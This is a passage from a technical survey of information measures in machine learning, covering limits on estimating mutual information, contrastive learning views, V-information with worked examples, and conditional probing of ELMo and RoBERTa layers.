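The figures are a best case because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator against the right answer. The difference of cross-entropies was accurate here, although it has no guarantee. On real text, the same method gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

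These limits are serious for I(X;R), the information a representation has about its whole input. For an injective encoder of news articles, I(X;R) equals the entropy of the articles. If the estimate that related articles share 120 bits is right, this entropy is at least 120 bits. Guaranteeing that I(X;R) is at least 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

For a property with few labels, the limits hardly matter. Sixteen part-of-speech tags have an entropy of at most 4 bits, so I(Y;R) is far below any value the theorem rules out. The probe's cross-entropy is also easy to estimate. McAllester and Stratos give a margin of error that depends on the number of examples and the largest possible loss on a single example. If the probe gives every tag a probability of at least 0.0001, the margin for the 24,958 test tokens that Pimentel and colleagues used for English is 0.11 bits at 95% confidence,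 provided the tokens are independent. The statistical problem with maximizing mutual information therefore does not carry over to probing for linguistic labels, but the objection that mutual information ignores the form of a representation still applies.

### The choice of views

Tschannen and colleagues kept the views fixed and varied the encoders and critics. Mutual information might still help explain which views work. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), Tian and colleagues argue that two views should share the information a task needs and as little else as possible. They report that accuracy first improves and then declines as the views share less information.

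In a hypothetical dataset, each picture shows one of ten equally common digits on one of eight equally common backgrounds, with digit and background independent. Two views with the same digit and background share 3.3 + 3 = 6.3 bits, but an encoder of limited capacity might represent the background and ignore the digit. If the second view keeps the digit but its background is chosen independently, the views share only the 3.3 bits about the digit, so that is all the encoder can learn from them. Reducing the mutual information has improved the training signal. If the views stop sharing the digit as well, they share nothing useful for the encoder to learn.

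This defence is compatible with the invertible encoders, since I(X₁;X₂) depends on the data and the choice of views, not the encoder. It also differs substantially from InfoMax, because in many cases it involves lowering mutual information. Nor does the number of shared bits determine which views are good. Views that share only the background have 3 bits in common, nearly as many as views that share only the digit, but they are useless for recognizing digits. Choosing good views requires knowing which information the task needs. Even well-chosen views do not explain why the resulting vectors suit a linear classifier.

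Wang and Isola (2020) address that question in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They consider vectors of length one, which lie on the surface of a sphere. Alignment means that two views of the same item have nearby vectors, and uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. The two losses are

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - r' \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert r - s \rVert^2}\right],$$

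where r and r′ represent two views of one item, r and s represent independently drawn items, and t is a positive constant. The connection with InfoNCE is direct when the critic is an inner product, because r · r′ = 1 − ‖r − r′‖²/2 for vectors of length one. A high score for the right partner then requires a small distance, and low scores for the others require large ones. Wang and Isola show that InfoNCE favours both properties as the number of negatives grows, and that training on the two losses directly works about as well or better.

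Unlike mutual information, alignment and uniformity depend on distances, so an invertible map can improve or ruin them. But they are not sufficient for a good representation either. Suppose an encoder sends all views of each picture to the same point on the sphere, chosen at random for that picture. Alignment is perfect and the points are spread evenly, but pictures of the same digit are scattered, so a linear classifier could only guess the digits in new pictures. Something else has to bring pictures of the same digit together. One candidate is the architecture, which would fit the convolutional encoder's advantage at equal values of the bound.

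### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose both kinds of account. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) presents the older one, while *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) likens contrastive training to training with class labels. The comparison with labels is plausible because negatives usually come from a different class than the anchor. With 1,000 equally common classes, a randomly drawn negative belongs to the anchor's class once in 1,000 draws on average, so pushing negatives away almost always separates different classes. With ten classes, as in MNIST, it pushes apart two members of the same class about once in ten draws.

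*Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (Livne, 2025) provides a more practical test. Livne's earlier model maximizes mutual information between inputs and representations and encourages the representations to form clusters, but it falls short on tasks that require telling inputs apart. With a contrastive term added, the model outperformed both the earlier version and InfoNCE on classification and regression with images and molecules. Comparing complete training methods cannot isolate the effect of mutual information, but the result agrees with Tschannen and colleagues' much smaller experiments.

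Tschannen and colleagues still call for a measure of information, but one that reflects a representation's geometry as well as its content and accounts for how hard the information is to extract. One candidate they name is V-information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020.

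## V-information: what a limited decoder can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, motivate V-information with the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Someone who intercepts them without the key learns almost nothing. Shannon observed that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computation, and cryptographers responded by studying adversaries with limited resources. V-information applies the same restriction to prediction by measuring how much better an observer can predict Y after seeing R when the observer may use only the decoders in a stated set V.

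### Predictive families and V-entropy

A decoder f in V takes a representation r and returns a probability distribution over the labels, f[r]. It also returns a distribution when there is no representation to look at, and the symbol for this is f[∅]. The two **V-entropies** are the best cross-entropies that decoders in V can achieve without and with the representation:

$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right].$$

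The infimum, inf, is the value that the losses in V can approach as closely as one likes, whether or not any single decoder reaches it. **V-information** is the difference:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R).$$

In the earlier corpus of 500 nouns and 500 verbs, R carried 0.531 bits of mutual information about the tag. Suppose an observer has only four decoders. One is the cautious probe, which gives probability 0.7 to the likelier tag, or 0.5 to each tag if it has no input. The other three ignore R and always give "noun" a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Without R, the observer does best by giving each tag a probability of 0.5, for a loss of one bit. With R, the cautious probe reduces the loss to 0.637 bits, so the V-information is 0.363 bits. This figure was only a lower bound on the mutual information, but it is the exact V-information because this observer has no better decoder.

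### The option to ignore the input

The three constant decoders are in the set because Xu and colleagues require what they call **optional ignorance**. If some decoder in V returns a distribution P for any input, then V must also contain a decoder f′ that returns P whatever the input:

$$f'[r] = P \ \text{ for every } r, \qquad f'[\varnothing] = P.$$

A set of decoders with this property is a **predictive family**.

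A set with a single decoder shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let f[∅] give each tag a probability of 0.5, let f[a] give "noun" 0.9, and let f[b] give "verb" 0.9. Now suppose that R is a coin toss with no connection to the tag. The loss without R is one bit. With R, the decoder is confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half, so its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.1 = 1.737 \text{ bits},$$

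and the "information" is −0.737 bits. The observer would do better not to look at R but has no decoder that disregards it. Adding the constant decoders that optional ignorance requires brings the loss with R back to one bit and the information to zero.

The opposite error is also possible. In a corpus with 90% nouns, a single decoder might give "noun" a probability of 0.9 for every r but only 0.5 for ∅. Its average loss would fall from 1 bit without a representation to 0.469 bits with one, so even a constant representation would seem to carry 0.531 bits.

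Under optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, because any prediction available without R is also available with it. It is also zero whenever R and Y are independent. In that case, for any r, a constant decoder can make the same guess about Y as f[r], so no value of r can lead to a lower loss than the best constant.

Most probes satisfy the requirement. For the linear probe softmax(Ar + b), setting A to zero makes the output distribution independent of r, and b can make that distribution match any label frequencies. A vector of zeros can stand in for ∅. As Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) note in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, H_V(Y) is then the entropy of the labels. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) note in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that most neural networks also meet the requirement easily if training can adjust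 all their parameters.

### From mutual information to R²

If V places no limits on the decoder and contains every function from representations to distributions, the best decoder returns the true probabilities p(y | r). Its KL divergence is then zero, so its loss is H(Y | R) and V-information equals the mutual information I(Y;R).

A much narrower family gives a quantity familiar from statistics. Let Y be a number or a vector of d numbers, and let each decoder predict a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of r plus a constant, with every variance fixed at ½. The negative log-density of such a Gaussian with mean μ is, in nats,

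$$-\ln f[r](y) = \lVert y - \mu \rVert^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln \pi.$$

The last term is the same with and without R, so it cancels. What remains is the total variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear regression:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Here R² is the coefficient of determination, the fraction of variance that the regression explains, and is unrelated to the representation R. If Y has a variance of 4 and the regression leaves a mean squared error of 1, then R² is 0.75 and the V-information is 3 nats.

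That figure depends on the units of Y. Measuring Y in units half as large would quadruple the V-information to 12 nats, while mutual information would not change. Dividing by the variance removes this dependence. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a study of forecasting, does this by using R² to measure how much usable information a text adds to a time series.

### When V-information exceeds mutual information

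In the regression example, if Y and R are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats. The V-information of 3 nats is more than four times as large because the predictive variance is fixed at ½. Y has variance 4, so the predictive distribution without R is much too narrow, and part of what R appears to contribute is correcting that misfit.

The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, R reveals the tag, and every decoder in V always gives one of the two tags a probability of 0.99. Without R, a decoder must favor the same tag every time and is wrong half the time, so its average log loss is 3.33 bits. With R, the loss is 0.01 bits. The V-information is the difference, about 3.3 bits, although the tag has an entropy of only one bit. The definition allows this family because it satisfies optional ignorance.

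*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, describes V-information as a lower bound on mutual information. That holds only if V can match the label frequencies. H_V(Y) then equals H(Y), and since H_V(Y | R) is never below H(Y | R),

$$I_V(R \to Y) \le H(Y) - H(Y \mid R) = I(Y;R).$$

The same condition determines how V-information can change when V grows. A larger family can only lower the two V-entropies or leave them unchanged, but V-information is their difference, so it can rise or fall. For example, adding a constant decoder that gives each tag probability 0.5 to the overconfident family lowers H_V(Y) from 3.33 bits to 1 and the V-information from 3.3 bits to 0.99. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore state that a task is sure to be at least as easy for the larger family only if both families can model the label distribution. Ordinary softmax probes meet this condition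 through the vector b, provided that training does not penalize b.

### The same two bits in two forms

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let Y be a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Compare two representations, R₁ = (a, b) and R₂ = (a, a XOR b):

| a | b | Y | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
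| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Either representation determines Y, so each has one bit of mutual information with it. Each can also be computed from the other.

Let V be the set of logistic classifiers, which compute a score s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + c and give Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The classifier with w₁ = w₂ = c = 0 gives each label probability 1/2, which matches the label frequencies, so H_V(Y) is one bit.

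For R₂, set w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2k and c = −k. The score is k when Y = 1 and −k when Y = 0, so the loss on every input is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ). At k = 10 this is about 0.00007 bits. The loss approaches zero as k grows but is never zero for finite k, which is why the definition needs an infimum instead of a minimum. Therefore H_V(Y | R₂) = 0 and the V-information is one bit.

For R₁, the V-information is exactly zero. The scores for the two inputs with Y = 0 are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. For the two inputs with Y = 1 they are w₂ + c and w₁ + c. Both pairs have the same average,

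$$m = c + \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}.$$

The loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y = 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when Y = 1. Both are convex functions of s, meaning that their graphs curve upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over a pair of scores is at least the loss at the average score. The classifier's expected loss is therefore at least

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + e^{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + e^{-m})
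&= \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}) \\
&\ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1 \text{ bit}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step holds because eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ is at least 2. A decoder that ignores R₁ achieves a loss of one bit, so H_V(Y | R₁) = 1 and R₁ provides no V-information about Y.

Accuracy would give a different answer, because a linear classifier can be 75% accurate on R₁. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, for example, it predicts Y correctly on three of the four inputs. But because the averages are equal, if three scores are large and in the right direction, the fourth must be even larger and in the wrong direction. Here the three correct scores have size 1 and the wrong one has size 3, so the expected loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

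The proof generalizes. *LEACE* shows that if the average vector is the same for every class, no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss. It also proves the converse for cross-entropy, so linear V-information is zero exactly when the class averages are equal. They are equal in R₁, where both are (½, ½), but not in R₂, where they are (½, 0) and (½, 1).

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the first half of this result to polynomial classifiers, which can do no better than a constant if the classes also agree in their higher moments, such as the average of the product ab. In R₁ that average is ½ when Y = 0 and 0 when Y = 1, and a quadratic classifier can solve the problem because a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. Allowing products of coordinates would therefore raise the V-information of R₁ from zero to one bit and leave that of R₂ unchanged. Almudévar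 and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the general point that two networks' representations can look different to a rigid observer and identical to a more expressive one.

### Information that computation makes usable

Computing R₂ from R₁ raises the V-information about Y from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality and consider it an advantage. Decrypting a message makes its topic easier to predict, and an image's label is easier to predict from a good encoder's output than from the pixels. Mutual information does not capture either improvement. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to the word "violation", because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The data-processing inequality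 still holds for mutual information, but it fails for many families when I is replaced with I_V.

For some combinations of processing and decoder family, processing still cannot increase V-information. Suppose that applying a function t and then any decoder in V is always equivalent to applying some decoder in V. An observer who has R can then do everything that an observer with t(R) can do, so I_V(t(R) → Y) cannot exceed I_V(R → Y). Linear maps and linear probes meet this condition, because a linear probe on Tr is also a linear probe on r. A layer that only multiplied its input by a matrix therefore could not make any property more usable to a linear probe. The XOR in R₂ is non-linear, so this argument does not apply to it.

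Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a linear classifier's predictions can reveal a protected attribute, such as gender, even when no linear classifier can predict that attribute directly. Researchers sometimes edit a network's representations to prevent such direct prediction, hoping to keep later linear classifiers from using the attribute. For example, suppose the points form four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, and the attribute alternates from quadrant to quadrant as in the XOR table. The linear V-information about the attribute can be zero. But a softmax classifier for another task with four labels, one per quadrant, can identify each point's quadrant, and its predicted label then reveals the attribute completely. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a non-linear step, even though the scores are linear. For tasks with only two labels, they prove that such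 a leak is impossible, though only for a simplified family whose classifiers output just two probability values.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can also change when the two variables are swapped. Let R be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be its absolute value. The average of R is zero both when Y = 0 and when Y = 1, so a linear classifier gets no information about Y from R. But a linear softmax that predicts R from Y can give R = 0 a probability close to 1 when Y = 0, and split the probability evenly between −1 and 1 when Y = 1, which yields the full mutual information of 0.918 bits. Xu and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

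Their examples from cryptography need care, however, because the infimum ranges over every decoder in V, no matter how hard it would be to find. If all the messages use one key and V contains every program that runs in reasonable time, then V contains the decryption program with the key built in. The V-information would be high, although no eavesdropper would know which decoder to choose. The example works if V is a narrow family that cannot decrypt at all, or if each message has its own random key. Cryptographers avoid this problem by drawing the secret at random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any polynomial-time observer who lacks the seed. V-information measures how well the best decoder in V performs, so it does not measure how many examples a probe needs, as Hewitt and colleagues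 note.

### What training a probe estimates

Hewitt and colleagues point out that the definition of H_V(Y | R) closely resembles an ordinary probing experiment. Choosing a kind of probe fixes V, and training the probe to minimize cross-entropy is a search for the infimum. The probe's average loss on held-out data estimates the expectation under the true distribution. H_V(Y) comes from a second probe trained without the representation or, for a softmax probe, from the label frequencies.

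Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound of 3.38 bits for English part-of-speech tags therefore also estimates the V-information of BERT's vectors for perceptrons of the sizes they tried. Under this interpretation, a difference between two layers' results can reflect a real difference between the layers, not just a difference in the probes' errors.

The estimate of V-information is usually too low, because a trained probe's expected loss cannot be below the infimum and is normally somewhat above it. The gap depends on the optimizer and the amount of training data. For a linear softmax probe, the training loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. There is no such guarantee for a perceptron, and either probe can overfit when there are few examples.

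Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the effect of overfitting when they trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, the estimates of V-information were at their lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models assigned lower probabilities to the correct labels long before they began to predict wrong ones. The true V-information could not have changed, since it depends only on the data distribution and the family of decoders. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights helps reduce overfitting. But a strong penalty also rules out some decoders in practice, so the result may describe a smaller family than the one the researcher named.

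### A guarantee for finite samples

Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the sample grows, provided that V is not too complex. They define the empirical V-information, Î_V, as the difference between the best average losses that V achieves on N examples, without and with the representation. The same examples serve to choose the decoder and to score it. If every log-probability that a decoder can assign lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

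$$\left| I_V(R \to Y) - \hat{I}_V(R \to Y) \right| \le 4\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(V) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This is a PAC (probably approximately correct) bound. Rad_N(V) is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. Each example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the strongest correlation between any decoder's log-probabilities and the signs, averaged over many draws. A family that can match random signs can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so its guarantee is weaker.

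A corollary applies the bound to linear predictors of a Gaussian mean with unit variance. Suppose that no input vector is longer than kₓ, no target is longer than k_y, and the weights have a norm of at most 1. With M = (kₓ + k_y)² + ln 2π, the published error bound is

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{4N}}\left(1 + 4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

If both maximum lengths are 1, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, then M is 5.84 and the error bound is 5.84/200 × 10.79 = 0.31 nats, with probability at least 90%. The published formula appears to contain a mistake. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by M/√(4N), and the theorem multiplies it by four, so the 1 in the brackets should be a 4. This correction raises the bound to 0.40 nats.

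Either figure is too large to be of much use. With unit variance, the V-information is half the reduction in squared error. A target of length at most 1 has a total variance of at most 1, so we know without any data that the true value lies between 0 and 0.5 nats. An empirical value of 0.2 nats would rule out almost none of that range. Reducing the corrected bound to 0.05 nats would take about 650,000 examples. If the inputs could have a length of up to 10, the bound for 10,000 examples would rise to 8.5 nats.

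The theorem also does not cover the standard linear softmax probe. Its weights are unlimited, so it can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, and no finite B exists. Limiting the weights can restore the guarantee, but it makes V smaller, so R₂ in the XOR example would have slightly less than one bit.

The result still matters in principle because the error falls in proportion to 1/√N for every distribution, and the corollary depends on the length of the vectors but not on their number of dimensions. McAllester and Stratos proved that no comparable guarantee is possible for large amounts of mutual information. For reporting an actual probe, a held-out test set gives a tighter margin, such as the 0.11 bits for the English part-of-speech loss. But that margin applies to one trained probe and doesn't show how much better the best probe in the family would have been.

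### Recovering trees and the order of video frames

Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that V-information can do much better on small samples than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, they simulated 20 ten-dimensional variables. The first was uniform, and each of the other 19 was a rotated or reflected copy of it plus Gaussian noise. They then tried to recover this structure, a star with the first variable at the centre, from samples of 10 to 5,000 examples.

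The classical method, the Chow–Liu algorithm, links variables into the tree with the largest total mutual information along its edges. Xu and colleagues ran it with three neural estimators of mutual information, including InfoNCE and NWJ, and compared the results with those of a version that used V-information. With linear Gaussian decoders, the V-information version recovered the correct tree from about 100 examples. InfoNCE was the best of the alternatives but made more errors than the V-information version at every sample size. The simulation suited these decoders because its true relationships were linear with Gaussian noise. The decoders also did consistently well in the other five simulations, some of which used exponential distributions.

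Another experiment is closer to the problem of comparing layers. It tested whether the algorithm could order the frames of 10,000 short videos of moving digits, each with 20 frames. In one version the digits moved deterministically. According to Xu and colleagues, every pair of frames then has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't reveal their order, just as it can't distinguish between injective layers. Using V-information, with the image-generating network PixelCNN++ as the decoder, the algorithm recovered the order as long as the frames were less than nine steps apart. When the digits moved partly at random, it recovered the order of all 20 frames.

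### An answer relative to V

One objection to V-information is that it is undefined until someone chooses V. R₁ has zero bits of V-information about Y if V contains only linear classifiers and one bit if V includes quadratic ones, and the data provide no basis for preferring either figure. A researcher who wants a representation to look informative, or uninformative, can therefore search for a family that gives that result.

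Xu and colleagues' fairness experiment shows how much can depend on this choice. They trained encoders to hide a sensitive attribute, such as age or gender, from one family of classifiers, and then tried to recover it with another. In one case, they trained the encoder against classifiers that weight the labels of training examples by distance, but a two-layer perceptron still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance. Across three datasets, classifiers usually extracted the least from representations trained against their own family. A claim that a representation contains no usable information about gender is therefore incomplete unless it names the family of classifiers.

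They answer the objection by saying that V-information is explicit about its assumptions, "as a feature instead of a bug". Neural estimators of mutual information also search a limited family of functions, and their results depend on that family even though the quantity they are meant to estimate does not. Tschannen and colleagues' comparison of critics shows this dependence. Hewitt and colleagues go further and treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. If V is the set of linear classifiers, high V-information supports the hypothesis that the property is linearly encoded.

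This reply is a good defense of V-information against the estimators. Mutual information itself involves no hidden assumption, since its definition doesn't use a family of decoders. But it has the same value for every injective representation of the input, so anyone who wants to compare such representations has to limit the decoder. It is better to state that limit than to leave it to the choice of software. Stating V does not justify it, however, and choosing a family that suits a given question is a separate problem.

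V also describes an outside observer, who need not resemble the network that produced the representation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have one bit of V-information about a binary outcome, relative to the same family. In use, one makes no classification errors and the other is wrong half the time. This is possible because V-information measures what the best decoder in the family can extract, not what the system's own decoder extracts.

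## Conditional probing: what a representation adds to a baseline

V-information measures how much information about a property a family of decoders can extract from a representation. Researchers usually also want to know how much of that information they could get from something simpler, such as the word itself. The common method, baselined probing, is to train one probe on a baseline B and another on the representation R, then subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. Hewitt and colleagues found a fault in this subtraction and proposed conditional probing to correct it.

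### How separate probes mislead

Suppose Y is a fair binary label, noun or verb. The baseline reveals the label for 80% of tokens, and the representation reveals it only for the other 20%. Each takes the value +1 where it reveals a noun, −1 where it reveals a verb and 0 where it reveals nothing. A linear probe can read this code, so the best losses are easy to work out:

| Input to the probe | Best loss (bits) | V-information (bits) |
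|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B and R | 0 | 1.0 |

R supplies the label for every token that B cannot label, so a probe with both inputs extracts 1.0 bit. R therefore adds 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits to the baseline. Baselined probing instead gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, which makes the representation look like a failure.

Hewitt illustrates the fault with a representation that stores a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's usual one. Such a representation would contain the most interesting part of the problem but score far below plain word vectors, because unusual uses are rare.

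The two measures differ by a quantity with a meaning of its own:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{conditional} - \text{baselined} &= \left[H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B,R)\right] - \left[H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid R)\right] \\
&= H_V(Y \mid R) - H_V(Y \mid B,R).
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the usable information that the baseline has and the representation lacks, 0.8 bits in the example. Baselined probing subtracts it from the representation's score. With unlimited decoders and a baseline computed from R, it is zero, so Pimentel and colleagues could define their gain over a control function as conditional information and still estimate it with separate probes. With a limited decoder, it can be large, because a word may be much harder to identify from its contextual vector than from its embedding.

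### The procedure and its definition

Conditional probing takes four steps:

1. Choose a family of probes V and a baseline B.
2. Train a probe on [B; 0], the baseline's vector followed by zeros, and measure its cross-entropy on held-out data.
3. Train a second probe from the same family on [B; R], the baseline's vector followed by the representation's, and measure its cross-entropy on the same data.
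4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

The zeros are only a placeholder. Any other constant would do, or one can train the first probe on B alone. The result is an estimate of conditional V-information,

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R).$$

The original definition of V-information handles a single input and uses ∅ to mark its absence. With several inputs, the definition would need a separate optional-ignorance condition for each subset that might be missing, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Hewitt and colleagues drop ∅ and replace any missing input with a constant.

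Divide the inputs into a known set C and an unknown set U. The new condition of optional ignorance is that for every decoder f in V and every constant a, the family also contains a decoder f′ with

$$f'[c, u] = f[c, a] \quad \text{for all } c \text{ and } u.$$

So whatever a decoder can predict when the unknown inputs are stuck at a, some decoder in the family can predict however those inputs vary. (The published formula would allow a different f′ for each value of c. The proof needs one f′ that works for all of them, which is also how the paper explains the condition in words.) The V-entropy given C is then

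$$H_V(Y \mid C) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[C, a](Y)\right],$$

and the choice of a makes no difference to its value. Conditional V-information is the fall in this entropy when one input moves from the unknown set to the known set.

Affine softmax probes and perceptrons with trainable weights meet the condition, because they can set the weights on an unknown input to zero and move its fixed contribution into the constant term. A perceptron whose first layer is random and frozen does not meet it, because that layer mixes B and R before any trainable weight can separate them.

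As with a single input, optional ignorance guarantees that the true value is never negative, because a decoder can always ignore R. An estimate can still be negative, as can the estimated gain over a control function. The estimate of R's contribution is negative when the probe on [B; R] has a larger shortfall from its optimum than the probe on [B; 0], and the difference between the shortfalls exceeds the true contribution.

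### Adding up contributions

Contributions add up when the inputs come in a fixed order:

$$I_V(B, R \to Y) = I_V(B \to Y) + I_V(R \to Y \mid B).$$

The equation holds because the two H_V(Y | B) terms cancel. Starting with R instead gives the same total but can divide it differently. If R in the example instead revealed the label for the 20% of tokens that B misses and for another 30% that B also covers, the baseline would contribute 0.8 bits and the representation 0.2 with B first, but each would contribute 0.5 bits with R first.

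Conditional probing credits the information two inputs share to whichever input comes first. For the layers of a network, it makes sense to put the embedding layer first, since the network computes all later layers from it. Two unrelated sources have no natural order, so a researcher should report the results for both orders.

### Information that B and R hold only jointly

Some information is available only from both inputs together. Suppose half of all tokens are words that are usually nouns, half are words that are usually verbs, and B gives the usual tag. In each group, 20% of tokens have the other tag, and R flags those tokens. The baseline B alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the tag. B and R together determine the tag, so R adds 0.722 bits of conditional mutual information.

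For a linear probe, R adds nothing to the baseline. To help, the flag would have to raise the score for "verb" when the word is usually a noun and lower it when the word is usually a verb, but a linear probe changes the score by the same amount whenever the flag is on. Because the two groups are symmetric and the loss is convex, the best weight for the flag is exactly zero. A perceptron with a hidden layer could recover all 0.722 bits. This is the XOR problem again, with one bit in the baseline and the other in the representation.

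Hewitt chose linear probes partly because they cannot learn such combinations, and so cannot make up for computation the network has not done. As a result, even when the probe's result is zero, R may still add information that a linear probe cannot use.

### ELMo and RoBERTa in 2021

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle a question about ELMo. Probes predict part of speech better from its first contextual layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang had suspected that this was because the word's identity is easier to extract from the first layer. Conditioning on the embedding layer, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, tests this suspicion because it gives the probes for both layers the word's identity directly.

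They ran affine softmax probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, using English text. The five properties were coarse part-of-speech tags (17 of them), finer English tags, dependency labels, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a sentence. For sentiment, the probe read the average of the word vectors. The ELMo results, in bits of V-information, were:

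| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, conditioning cuts the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Word identity therefore accounts for about half of that lead, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was partly right.

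RoBERTa has more layers, so the pattern is clearer. Subtracting the published losses gives these values:

| Property and measure | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech, baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Coarse part of speech, conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label, baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| Dependency label, conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
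| Named entity, baselined | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Named entity, conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment, baselined | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment, conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined score for part of speech falls by 20%, but the conditional score falls by only 3%. The larger drop mostly reflects the loss of information that was already in the embeddings, while the information added by context stays readable almost to the top of the network. Conditioning also slightly flattens the curve for dependency labels, but it doesn't change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

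The tables also show how large the estimation errors are. In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than the corresponding baselined score, yet it is lower for sentiment at layer 4 and for named entities at layer 8. Errors of several thousandths of a bit are therefore common, and the small decline in the conditional part-of-speech score may be only estimation error. The decline of 0.044 bits in the baselined score is much too large to be estimation error.

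This evidence dates from 2021 and covers two models released in 2018 and 2019, tested only on English, with one family of probes and no error bars. It shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusions drawn about a network's layers. It provides little evidence about how current language models encode the same properties across their layers.

### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

Conditional probing says how much a representation adds, but not how much it could have added. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting two reference points beside every probe score. The floor is the best score attainable from a declared set of simple inputs, which takes the role of B. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input X. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that a probe on R recovers:

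$$U = \frac{s(R) - s(B)}{s(X) - s(B)}.$$

Here s is accuracy for labels and the fraction of variance explained for numerical properties. A probe that explains 0.6 of the variance recovers half the headroom if the floor is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8, but none of it if the floor is 0.6.

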